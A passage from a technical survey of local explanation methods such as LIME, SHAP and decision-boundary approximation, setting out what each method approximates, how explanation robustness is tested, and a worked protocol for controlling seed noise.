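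The test also needs to include LIME with a wider neighbourhood, to show whether smoothing first does anything that a larger bandwidth doesn't. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), whose *S-LIME* is a different method with the same name, found that LIME's surrogate can degenerate when the bandwidth is too small. Smoothing could therefore appear to help only because the LIME it was compared with had too narrow a bandwidth.

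The next table shows the results of applying these controls to C-LIME on the step at x = 0.5. The last column is a large-sample estimate of the typical sampling error in the slope.

| Setup | Fitting width | Samples | Queries per sample | Total queries | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.0044 |
| Smoothing first, σ₁ = 0.1 | 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 500,000 | 0.0042 |
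| Same query budget | 1 | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 0.0004 |
| Same budget, wider fit | 1.005 | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 0.0004 |

Smoothing a model's predictions before running LIME takes 100 times as many queries and reduces the error by only about 3%, because most of the error comes from where the 5,000 samples happen to fall. Spreading the same queries over 500,000 separate points reduces the error by 90%, and this wider fit has the same expected slope as smoothing first.

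### Later evidence

Jobson's experiment appears to have no published replication. A replication would need different data, because scikit-learn deprecated the Boston housing set over a variable based on an assumption about race. Its documentation page, *sklearn.datasets.load boston*, suggests housing data from California or Ames, Iowa, instead.

Khan and colleagues ran the closest later test of the hypothesis, making the model itself smoother during training. They trained three versions of a four-layer network, with a tight limit on the steepness of each layer, a looser limit and no limit. They tested SHAP, RISE (which averages the predictions made when a feature is present) and CXPlain (which estimates the effect of removing a feature), but not LIME. For pairs of inputs within a set distance of each other, they measured how often the explanations differed by at most λ times the distance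 between the inputs. With all three methods, the version with the tight limit met this condition for every pair at a smaller λ than the other two did.

Khan and colleagues also proved that if a model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, its SHAP explanation changes by at most 2√d · L, where d is the number of features. This supports the idea that smoother models have more robust explanations, but their measure depends on scale, as Jobson's does. Dividing a model's outputs by ten would shrink both L and the differences between explanations tenfold without making the reasons any more consistent.

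Their results for LIME are less favourable to the hypothesis. On four benchmark datasets, they compared a neural network with a logistic regression, whose predicted probability follows a smooth curve. They averaged the share of pairs that met the condition over values of λ from 0.1 to 1.1. LIME did worse on the logistic regression on all four datasets. On home-equity loan data, for example, it scored 0.045 for the logistic regression and 0.506 for the neural network. The logistic regressions may have been steeper or produced larger coefficients, so this doesn't refute Jobson, but it shows that a model with smooth predictions can still have unstable LIME explanations by this measure.

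Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, tested smoothing a model before explaining it, using random masks instead of Gaussian noise. Their smoothed model averages predictions over copies of an input that keep each feature with probability λ, so a smaller λ means heavier smoothing. They call an explanation stable if the model predicts the same class from the selected features alone as it does after a few more are added. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally improved stability for both image and text models. But the explanations in this test were random selections of a quarter of the features. The test therefore shows that smoothing makes predictions less sensitive to added features, but it doesn't show whether smoothing makes LIME choose similar features for similar inputs.

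Khan and colleagues' explanations describe the model that people would use, whereas Jobson's describe an average that the bank never uses to make a decision. The bank could fix this mismatch by also basing its decisions on the smoothed predictions, but that would require 100 queries per applicant and might reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy changed little at λ = 0.5 but fell significantly under the heavier smoothing of λ = 0.25.

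## What do these methods approximate, and what do they leave out?

An explanation of a smoothed model and an explanation of the original can disagree and both be correct, because they describe different models. We therefore need to know what an explanation approximates before calling it inaccurate. The methods discussed so far approximate five different things: the prediction at the input, the slope there, the average behaviour of a neighbourhood, the nearest decision boundary and the effect of removing features.

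### Five targets for one applicant

The step function gives a different result for each target. The applicant's margin is 0.5 and the cut-off is 0. Suppose half of all applicants are above the cut-off.

| Target | Result for the applicant at 0.5 | Methods that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the input | 1 | SLISE, KernelSHAP |
| Slope at the input | 0 | Plain gradient |
| Average behaviour of a neighbourhood | Slope of 0.352 with σ = 1 | C-LIME, SmoothGrad, Parzen window |
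| Nearest decision boundary | At 0, half a unit below | ABLE |
| Effect of removing features | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Occlusion, KernelSHAP |

SmoothGrad is meant to describe how the model behaves near the input, but it fails to do so for the step function, where it returns 0 because of the jump. KernelSHAP appears twice because it measures the effect of removing features and its scores also account exactly for the prediction. LIME is hard to classify because its scores measure the effect of removing patches from images or words from text, but compare bands of values in binned tabular data. A user who sees only the list of scores can't tell which of these they measure.

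None of the methods recovers the model's internal computation. A bank could program the step as a single comparison or as a neural network with a million weights. If the two versions' outputs matched on every input, their explanations would also match, apart from sampling noise.

The methods don't reveal causes in the world either. If the bank's model favours applicants with a landline, a correct explanation gives the landline a positive score. Installing one would improve an applicant's chance of approval but not their ability to repay the loan.

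### Where LIME misses the neighbourhood

LIME's samples for tabular data come from the whole dataset, and only the kernel makes the fit local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that this lets features with global influence hide features that matter only locally. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points forming two interlocking crescents, and used LIME to draw a boundary line for each of three points. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes, which followed the overall shape of the data.

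To measure the problem, they drew new points from a small ball around each input and compared the surrogate's ranking of these points with the forest's labels. They scored the match by AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance. LIME scored 0.89 on the crescents and 0.67 on the credit-card default data.

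Narrowing the kernel wasn't enough. With a kernel width tuned for each dataset, LIME's score rose to 0.96 on the crescents but only to 0.70 on the credit data, and it fell from 0.85 to 0.83 on the tennis data. Laugel and colleagues' own method, Local Surrogate, instead searches in a growing sphere around the input until it finds a point of the other class, then draws its samples around that point. It scored 0.97 on the crescents, 0.85 on the credit data and 0.98 on the tennis data. This test suits Local Surrogate because an AUC requires both classes in the ball, so the test measures performance close to a boundary, where Local Surrogate trains.

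Binning can make LIME misstate how much each feature matters, even when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived a formula for LIME's coefficients when the model is linear, the samples are Gaussian and there is no penalty. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so a feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. For f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, where both features matter equally, they obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

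The one-feature model f(x) = x shows how this happens. The feature is standardised and normally distributed, and the applicant's value is 0.5, which falls in the quartile band from 0 to 0.67. LIME's coefficient is then the weighted average output inside the band minus the weighted average outside it. The table applies their formula with the kernel exp(−D²/2σ²). The correct slope is 1 and the correct prediction is 0.5.

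| Bandwidth σ | LIME's coefficient | Surrogate's prediction for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.695 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Very wide | 0.43 | 0.32 |

At σ = 0.695, the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the band, so the average output is the same inside and outside the band, and the coefficient is zero. With a slightly narrower kernel, the coefficient is negative, even though the output always rises with x.

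The last column shows the error that Garreau and von Luxburg found at the input itself. Because of the binning, the surrogate predicts the model's average output over the band instead of its output for the applicant. More samples don't help, because they only bring the surrogate closer to that average.

Whether the coefficient vanishes depends on how distance is measured. Garreau and von Luxburg used the distance between the original feature values, whereas the LIME library by default compares the rows of ones and zeros. With the default, a feature's exact value within a band does not affect a sample's weight, and the coefficient in the example stays at 0.43 for every bandwidth. The prediction error remains, and Garreau and von Luxburg suggest treating it as a hint of how reliable the explanation is, since LIME is meant to be readable rather than very accurate.

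### Fitting the boundary itself

In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) argue that a local explanation of a classifier should approximate its decision boundary rather than its probabilities. Developers usually train classifiers to predict the right class, and their probabilities are often poorly calibrated. The probabilities are also of little use to the person affected. Someone refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have lowered their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably does care what would have changed the decision.

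Decision boundary approximation (DBA) starts from the training records nearest to the applicant among those the model puts in the other class. It draws a straight line from the applicant to each of these records and repeatedly halves the interval in which the prediction changes, until it locates the boundary on that line. It keeps the boundary point closest to the applicant, generates samples on both sides of it and fits a logistic regression to their labels. DBA has the same target as ABLE, but because it searches along lines towards real records, the amount of computation it needs hardly depends on the number of features.

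DBA was tested against a known answer using generated images of artificial flowers, each assigned to a class by two linear rules about its shape and colour. An image network learned to reproduce these classes with 98.75% accuracy. The direction of each explanation was then compared with the rules using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Over 50 images, the average similarity to the better-matching rule was 0.925 for DBA and 0.719 for a version of LIME adapted to the same features. For the rule with the nearest boundary, the averages were 0.858 and 0.570.

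Changing what a method approximates can reverse the sign of a feature's score. For one patient in a heart-disease dataset, DBA scored the recorded number of major vessels as strong evidence for a diagnosis of heart disease, while LIME scored it as strong evidence against. Vlassopoulos and colleagues attribute the conflict to the methods' different goals.

Two correct explanations can disagree about the sign of a feature's effect. Suppose the bank's approval score rises steeply at a margin of 0, peaks at 2 and then declines slightly without falling below the approval threshold. For an applicant at 3, a higher margin lowers the score, so the slope is negative. But the nearest boundary is at 0, where a higher margin turns a rejection into an approval. The negative sign is right for someone studying the score, while someone who wants to know what kept the applicant from being rejected needs the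 positive one.

On four further datasets, Vlassopoulos and colleagues moved each input in the direction of its explanation and measured how far it had to go to reach the decision boundary. The distance was shortest with DBA on all four. On breast-cancer data, MAPLE's directions never reached the boundary for 29.3% of inputs, compared with 2.2% for LIME and none for DBA. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since LIME and MAPLE approximate the probabilities around the input. The result shows that these two methods are poor guides to changing a decision, but not that they describe the probabilities badly.

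### Removing features, and two more places to smooth

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide a prediction among the features. Let v(S) be the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S and fills in the others from a reference population. With d features, the score for feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with j added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In words: reveal the applicant's features one at a time in random order, and record how much the expected output changes when j is revealed. The score is the average change over all orders. The scores add up to the applicant's prediction minus the population's average prediction.

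KernelSHAP obtains these scores from a regression like LIME's. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it is the special case with Shapley weights and no penalty. With LIME's own kernel, the scores don't satisfy the axioms that define the Shapley value, one of which requires them to account for the whole prediction.

Because the reference population is usually the whole dataset, SHAP isn't local in the way a slope is. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, demonstrate this with the model

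f(x) = 2x₂² if x₁ is positive, and −x₂² otherwise.

With x₂ fixed at 2, the output is 8 when x₁ is positive and −4 otherwise. A small change in x₁ can flip the output only near 0, but SHAP and tabular LIME each give x₁ a score whose size does not depend on its distance from that boundary.

SHAP gives x₁ the same score at 0.1 as at 2 because only the sign of x₁ enters the calculation. If both features have a standard normal distribution in the population, the expected output is 0.5 when neither value is known. It is 2 when we know only that x₁ is positive, 2 when we know only that x₂ = 2, and 8 when we know both. Revealing x₁ first therefore adds 1.5 and revealing it second adds 6, so its score is the average of the two, 3.75.

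A local linear fit has the opposite problem, because it mixes the two sides of the boundary. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that such a fit gave x₂ a positive score when x₁ was between −0.4 and 0, even though raising x₂ lowers the output there. C-LIME's formula gives nearly the same range. With σ = 1, its expected score for x₂ is 4(3p − 1), where p is the share of perturbed copies with a positive x₁, and this is positive when x₁ is above −0.43. At x₁ = −0.2 the score is about 1.05, while the model's slope is −4. The score is the correct slope of the smoothed function, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the model's slope.

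Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' first proposal, Neighbourhood SHAP, keeps the Shapley rule but fills in the missing features mainly from people who resemble the applicant. It replaces the expected output v(S) by

Σ dᵢ f(x_S, xᵢ) / Σ dᵢ,

where (x_S, xᵢ) combines the applicant's known features with the remaining features of person i, and the weight dᵢ = exp(−D²/σ²) falls with the distance between the two people in those remaining features. Statisticians call a weighted average of this form a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and the Parzen-window imitation of a classifier has the same form. As σ grows, the scores approach ordinary SHAP, and as σ shrinks to zero, they all vanish. Trying another σ needs no new queries, because only the weights change.

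The local reference also changes what the sum of the SHAP values measures. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.6, and the average score is 0.4 for all applicants and 0.7 for similar applicants. The SHAP values add up to 0.2, the applicant's difference from the overall average, while the Neighbourhood SHAP values add up to −0.1, the difference from the average for similar applicants.

Their other proposal, Smoothed SHAP, computes ordinary SHAP scores for many similar people and then averages the scores. It suits features that vary or are hard to measure. Their example is a model that predicts fitness partly from body weight. Weight changes during the day, so an explanation for one exact weight would be needlessly precise. They also prove a Lipschitz bound for Smoothed SHAP that tightens as the bandwidth grows.

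One can smooth the model, the reference population, or the finished explanations, and the choice affects the score. The table gives the score for x₁ in the example above, with σ = 1 in the kernel. For Smoothed SHAP, only x₁ varies between neighbours.

| x₁ | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP | Smoothed SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.16 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.14 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.10 | 3.67 |

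Neighbourhood SHAP gives x₁ its highest score near the boundary, because replacing x₁ with values from similar people often changes the output there. But Smoothed SHAP gives x₁ its lowest score there, because it averages scores of 3.75 on one side with scores of −3.75 on the other, and these cancel. Smoothing finished explanations to make them steadier can therefore hide a feature's influence where the decision depends on it most.

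Neither change guarantees realistic queries. Ordinary SHAP combines the features of different people and may query the model far from any real data. This leaves its explanations open to manipulation. Neighbourhood SHAP reduces this risk when the neighbourhood is small and the data have no large gaps.

### Reproducing the prediction

SHAP's scores account for the prediction exactly, but every feature usually gets one. LIME can limit itself to a few features, but its surrogate may contradict the prediction it explains. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require both properties at once. They describe an applicant by yes-or-no statements, coded 1 and −1, and look for a list of weights w with at most k non-zero entries that satisfies the anchoring condition

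w·x = f(x).

In one example, a bank charges an applicant 8% interest. The explanation is that low debts take 3 percentage points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11.

They judge an explanation by two errors, both based on the loss ¼(y − y′)², which is 1 when two labels differ and 0 when they agree. The fidelity error is the expected loss between the surrogate's output and the black box's output over a neighbourhood. The relevance error is the expected loss between the black box's output for the applicant x and its output for the neighbours z that have the same surrogate score, w·z = w·x. If an explanation attributes an approval to high income and low debts, and the bank rejects 2% of the people who share both, the relevance error is 0.02.

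Minimising one of the two errors can give a different explanation from minimising the other. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a long credit history, or who has both a high income and low debts. It approves an applicant with a short history, a high income and low debts. If the neighbourhood contains all eight combinations of these three features equally often, the best explanations with an intercept and one feature are as follows.

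| Explanation | Feature named | Surrogate's output for the applicant | Fidelity error | Relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit without anchoring | Short credit history | −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Best fit with anchoring | High income (or low debts) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Credit history is the best single predictor of the bank's decisions, so an ordinary regression picks it. But the surrogate then gives the applicant −0.5, which is closer to a rejection (−1) than to the bank's actual approval (1). The bank rejects three quarters of people with the same short history, so that history can hardly be the reason for the approval. Knowing that the bank approved the applicant despite the short history is still useful, but it doesn't explain why the bank did so.

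Koriche and colleagues proved that a small fidelity error guarantees a small relevance error if the explanation is anchored. They draw neighbours with a probability that falls by a factor of e^(−c) for every feature that differs from the applicant's, so a larger c means a narrower neighbourhood. Then

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−c))ᵏ × fidelity error.

When the surrogate gives a neighbour the same output as the applicant, that output is f(x), so the relevance error and the fidelity error use the same loss there. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by the probability of drawing such a neighbour. Any neighbour that matches the applicant on the k chosen features qualifies, and a match has probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−c))ᵏ. For k = 5, this means the relevance error is at most 4.8 times the fidelity error at c = 1 and 1.3 times at c = 3. However, an explanation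 with a small relevance error can still have a large fidelity error.

The experiments compared two algorithms introduced in the paper with LIME at its default settings. One finds the best anchored explanation with an exact solver, and the other approximates it in about a tenth of a second. The black boxes were neural networks trained on 16 datasets, and the experiments covered 10 predictions from each, using 5,000 samples, five coefficients and c = 1.

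LIME violated the anchoring condition in all 160 cases. Its average gap between w·x and f(x) ranged from 0.026 on medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was above 1, which is large enough for the surrogate to predict the wrong class, as in the example above.

LIME often had the lower fidelity error because it doesn't have to satisfy the condition. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, its error was 0.094, compared with 0.104 for the exact solver. This advantage grew with the anchoring gap (correlation 0.92). LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. It was typically 1.3 times the exact solver's, and about six times on credit approvals (0.043 against 0.007). On the four datasets tested with different numbers of samples, both of the paper's algorithms had a lower relevance error with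 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

This difference is large, but Koriche and colleagues designed their framework to minimise relevance error, and LIME was not designed to do that. Their explanation, that no amount of data can make up for the missing anchor, also needs correcting. Multiplying all of LIME's weights by f(x)/(w·x) would anchor any explanation whose output at the input isn't zero, but it would leave the relevance error unchanged, because the surrogate would still fail to distinguish the same neighbours from the applicant. The higher error must therefore come mainly from which features LIME selects. An anchored fit tends to select features that support the prediction, since their contributions have to add up to it. LIME tends to select features that predict outputs across the whole neighbourhood, and more samples only make that selection more consistent.

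### How much can one explanation rule out?

All five targets describe the model at or around one input, and a complicated model can behave quite differently a short distance away. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user can infer from a single explanation about the model's other predictions. The paper's first version had a stronger title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

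They start with the set of all models that the user considers possible. Learning the model's prediction for the applicant removes some models from this set, and learning the explanation removes more. They then draw a random list of other applicants. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it rules out a pattern of predictions on that list that was still possible after learning the prediction, and uninformative otherwise.

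If the user knows that the model is linear, one prediction and its gradient determine the whole model, so the gradient is informative. If the model may also have tiny ripples, like x + 0.1 sin(100x), the gradient at one point can be almost anything, so it is uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is also uninformative if the model may be any differentiable function, even with a limit on steepness. Given any list of other applicants, one can give the function any permitted gradient at the input by changing it only in a surrounding region too small to contain any of them. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how quickly it can change.

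SHAP uses more of the input space, but a similar argument applies to decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP's scores depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the other applicants in a tiny box that contains no such inputs, and give each box any output without changing the SHAP scores. SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a maximum depth, because this limits the number of boxes.

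The proofs support a narrower conclusion than the original title, because the definition counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Suppose a rule has the 2% error mentioned earlier, so the bank approves 98% of people with a high income and low debts. Most people would find this rule useful, but under Günther and colleagues' theorem on if-then rules, it is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because everyone on a finite list could belong to the other 2%. For these trees, only a rule without exceptions counts as informative. But the definition is lenient in another respect, since an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny area around the input.

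The result matters most when someone needs a guarantee, for example in a legal dispute. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may be less of a problem for exploring data or finding bugs. They propose supplying extra information with the explanation, such as proof that the gradient is stable near the input. Collecting more explanations isn't enough, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of them.

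The paper describes LIME and SmoothGrad as variants of the gradient, but smoothing changes the argument. A change to the model in a tiny region can completely alter the gradient at a point while barely affecting an average over a neighbourhood. When the model's outputs are bounded, Gaussian smoothing also limits how quickly the slope of the smoothed function f_σ can change, as the paper's theorem requires. The smoothed slope is therefore informative about f_σ. However, it is compatible with any list of the bank's actual decisions, because a finite number of applicants has no weight in a continuous average.

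## How is the robustness of a local explanation tested?

A user needs to know whether an explanation's scores would stay the same on another run, for a slightly different applicant, or after the bank retrains its model. One can test this in four ways: by repeating the explanation with a new random seed, changing the input slightly, changing the model or its training data, or proving a limit on how much the explanation can change. A method can pass one test and fail another. DLIME, for example, gives the same explanation on every run, but a small change to the input can still alter its scores.

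### The same input with a new seed

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, run LIME several times on one input and calculate two indices. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs pick the same features:

VSI = average over all pairs of runs of (number of shared features)/p,

where p is the number of features in each explanation. Suppose p = 2 and three runs pick debts and income, debts and income again, and debts and years in job. The three pairs of runs share 2, 1 and 1 features, so the VSI is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67, or 67 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

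The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the sizes of the coefficients across runs. For each feature, one puts a 95% confidence interval around its coefficient in every run and calculates the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap. The CSI is the average share over all features. If the coefficient for debts is −0.40, −0.38 and −0.25 in three runs, each give or take 0.05, only the first two intervals overlap, so the share for debts is 1/3.

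A low CSI mainly shows that the coefficients' confidence intervals are too narrow, not that the seed noise is large. Ignoring the ridge penalty, accurate intervals from two runs overlap about 99% of the time, however few samples the runs use, because noisier coefficients have wider intervals. The intervals can be too narrow when LIME's kernel gives most samples almost no weight, because the interval formula still counts those samples. If 50 of 5,000 samples share all the weight equally, the intervals are ten times too narrow and only about 22% of pairs overlap.

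Visani and colleagues tested the indices on 56,311 loan records from Italian lenders. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model on 20 features and ran LIME 10 times on one applicant, with seven features per explanation. The indices distinguished a suitable kernel width and ridge penalty, which gave consistent explanations, from a bad choice, which gave a different explanation on each run. VSI scores should be compared with a baseline of 35, because two random lists of seven features out of 20 share 2.45 on average. The researchers also warn that a stable explanation may not be close to the model. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore uses R² alongside both indices when tuning LIME.

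*ITL-LIME* measures seed stability by the Jaccard index of the top three features over five runs. Across two kinds of black box and four small datasets, with 40 records from each, LIME's averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.92. DLIME and ITL-LIME both averaged 1.00.

### A small change to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure input robustness by the local Lipschitz estimate,

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within ε of x,

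where e(x) is the list of scores. Suppose an applicant's scores for debts and income are −0.40 and 0.10. For a neighbour at a distance of 0.1 they are −0.34 and 0.18, which is a change of 0.1 and a ratio of 1. If another neighbour at a distance of 0.05 also has scores of −0.34 and 0.18, the ratio is 2, so the estimate is at least 2.

Nobody can check every neighbour, so they searched for the one with the largest ratio using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the ratios found so far to choose the next neighbour. For COMPAS, whose features are categories, they compared only real records from a test set of about 600. Most of the methods tested were sensitive to input changes that barely affected the prediction, and LIME and SHAP were more sensitive than the gradient-based methods. Because LIME and SHAP take longer to run, the search had only 40 attempts per input for them, compared with 200 for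 the others. A longer search can raise the largest ratio found but never lower it, so the shorter search favoured LIME and SHAP.

Gradient-based methods also did badly. In one example, an image network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and a nearly identical copy 0.7307, yet the two gradient maps looked very different. Gradient maps involve no random sampling, so seed noise can't explain the difference.

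*ITL-LIME* applies the same ratio to small datasets. The method adds similar records from a larger, related dataset to the input's real neighbours. For example, to explain a prediction for a diabetes patient in the Virgin Islands, it borrows records from a pool of 96,738 patients on the US mainland. In this case, with a support vector machine as the black box, ITL-LIME scored 0.77 and LIME 1.11. DLIME, which uses real records but borrows none, scored 0.85, so using real records may account for much of the improvement. Across all eight combinations of dataset and black box, ITL-LIME's scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 and LIME's from 0.88 to 1.28.

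Another approach compares each feature's share of the explanation. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, rescale the scores to sum to 1 and compute

R(x) = 1 − average of JSD(ẽ(x), ẽ(x + δ)),

where ẽ is the rescaled explanation and δ is Gaussian noise. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far two sets of shares are from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. If debts fall from 80% of the explanation to 60% and income rises from 20% to 40%, the divergence is 0.035 and the robustness is 0.965. If the two features swap places completely, so that debts have 20% and income 80%, the robustness is still 0.72.

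The test used data on malnutrition in Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features, and compared the explanations of 30 records with those of 10 noisy copies of each. On a random forest, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. On a neural network, LIME scored slightly higher, at 0.738 against 0.694. A complete swap of two features can score 0.72, so LIME's explanations could have changed a lot despite these scores.

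For text, the test can use the kinds of change that real users make. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, introduced typos, deleted or reordered words, substituted synonyms, and translated texts into German and back. They scored each word by how much the model's confidence fell without it, and measured the

flip rate = share of texts whose top-scoring word changes.

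If the top word changes in 25 of 200 texts, the flip rate is 0.125. The study covered 64,800 cases and six models. The flip rate averaged 0.470 for BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read a whole text at once, and 0.125 for four generative language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a smaller comparison on BERT, the flip rate was 0.744 for LIME, compared with 0.589 for removing one word at a time.

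Deleting words gave flip rates of 0.834 for the two older models and 0.198 for the generative ones, while reordering words gave 0.692 and 0.221. Some flips after a deletion are unavoidable, since the deleted word may be the top one. The published formula also compares the top word's position rather than the word itself. Unless the code corrects for this, deleting a word that comes before the top word counts as a flip even when the top word stays the same.

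### A different model

An explanation can also change because someone retrains the model. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divide the variance of a feature's score R into two parts:

Var(R) = Var(mean score for each model) + average of Var(R within one model).

The first term is the variation between models, and the second is the variation between runs of the explainer on the same model. Suppose the bank trains two equally good models. Two LIME runs on the first model give debts weights of −0.45 and −0.35, and two on the second give −0.25 and −0.15. The model means are −0.40 and −0.20, so the variance between models is 0.01. The variance between runs on each model is 0.0025. The total is 0.0125, of which 80% comes from the models and 20% from LIME.

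Drawing more samples reduces LIME's share but not the models' share. The models' share shows that the training data don't determine how much debts matter. Separating the two shares requires running LIME several times on each model. Chen and colleagues ran it once per model, which they point out measures only the total. Their models classified disturbances in electrical signals, and the five in their main ensemble differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The same formula works for a change of training data if one trains each model on a different resample of the records.

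### What can distort the results

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score on all of these tests, and real methods can come close to producing one. For some nearly certain predictions of a boosted-tree model, SHAP gave every feature in the Madagascar data a score of zero. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny number to each score to avoid dividing by zero, which turns every all-zero explanation into the same list of equal shares. SHAP's robustness on this model was 0.978, its highest in the study. Ralinirina and colleagues recognise that such explanations are uninformative.

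The generative language models may have benefited in a similar way. When several words tie for the top score, Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost. If a model is so certain that removing any single word makes no measurable difference, they always choose the first word and the flip rate is zero. Reporting how often all the words tie would show whether this explains part of the gap between 0.470 and 0.125.

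One safeguard is to report fidelity alongside robustness, but the fidelity measure has to be higher when the named features matter more to the prediction. Ralinirina and colleagues remove an explanation's top features and calculate 1 minus the relative change in the prediction. They take a high value to mean that the features matter, but the formula gives 1 when removing them changes nothing. LIME's 0.984 for its top three features on the neural network means that removing them changed the prediction by only about 1.6%. Their Trust Score averages robustness and this fidelity measure, so naming irrelevant features raises an explanation's score.

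The model may also behave differently at the two inputs, in which case the explanation ought to change. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis on texts whose predicted label stayed the same. BERT's flip rate only fell from 0.475 to 0.471, so changed predictions weren't the main cause. But the score can change a lot while the label stays the same, and the slope can change even if the score doesn't. Chen and colleagues shifted each electrical waveform by four samples, which moves the disturbance and should move the explanation with it. After they realigned the explanations, the average maps before and after the shift had a correlation of about 0.8. With noise at a tenth of the signal's amplitude, the correlation was only 0.14.

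Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that whether an explanation should be steadier than the model depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its reliance on background noise, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the features that the model uses consistently. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes models, for which the correct explanations are known. LIME appeared to be the least robust of three methods but also the most accurate.

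Changing a feature's units can change a Lipschitz ratio by a factor of a million. Suppose two applicants' incomes differ by 2 thousand pounds, and the slope for income changes from 0.004 to 0.006 per thousand. The ratio is 0.002/2 = 0.001. If income is measured in pounds, the slope changes by 0.000002 over a distance of 2,000, so the ratio is 0.000000001. Categorical features cause a related problem. *ITL-LIME* adds slight noise to numerical features but draws categorical ones at random, so a perturbation meant to be small can turn a smoker into a non-smoker.

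Finally, variation between random seeds can be mistaken for sensitivity to the input, as it can in Jobson's score. The table shows C-LIME's ratios for the step function at x = 0.5, with σ = 1, 5,000 samples and a typical sampling error of 0.0044 in each explanation.

| Distance between inputs | True ratio | Typical ratio with separate random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
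| 0.001 | 0.18 | 6.2 |

The noise stays the same size while the distance shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. The neighbour test of Agarwal and colleagues has this problem when it uses few perturbations.

### A protocol that controls for these problems

1. Standardise the numerical features and choose changes that could really occur, such as a slightly different income. Test changes of category separately.
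2. Query the model at both inputs and report how much its score changes. Analyse pairs with nearly equal scores separately from the rest, and realign the explanations if the change moves features around.
3. Explain each input m times with different seeds. Report the seed noise, and then estimate the true squared change as

   D² = ‖ē(x) − ē(x′)‖² − (s² + s′²)/m,

   where ē is the average explanation, and s² and s′² are the variances of a single run at each input, summed over the features.
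4. Divide the average change between close pairs by the average difference between randomly chosen pairs. A constant explanation then gives 0/0 instead of a perfect score. Report fidelity on fresh points near the input as well.
5. Repeat the procedure on several retrained models, with several runs on each, and split the variance. With few runs per model, subtract the seed variance divided by the number of runs from the variance between models.
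6. Give every explanation method the same number of queries and the same number of search attempts.

The number of runs needed in the third step depends on the distance between the inputs. For the step function, reducing the seed noise to a tenth of the true change takes about 11 runs per input at a distance of 0.1 and about 1,200 at 0.01. Using the same random perturbations around both inputs often reduces this number because much of the noise cancels, but seed stability then needs a separate test. The second step can't rule out a real change in the model's slope, even if the score stays the same. Testing the method on a model with a known correct explanation helps, because one can then compare the change in the explanation with the correct change.

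### From a search to a proof

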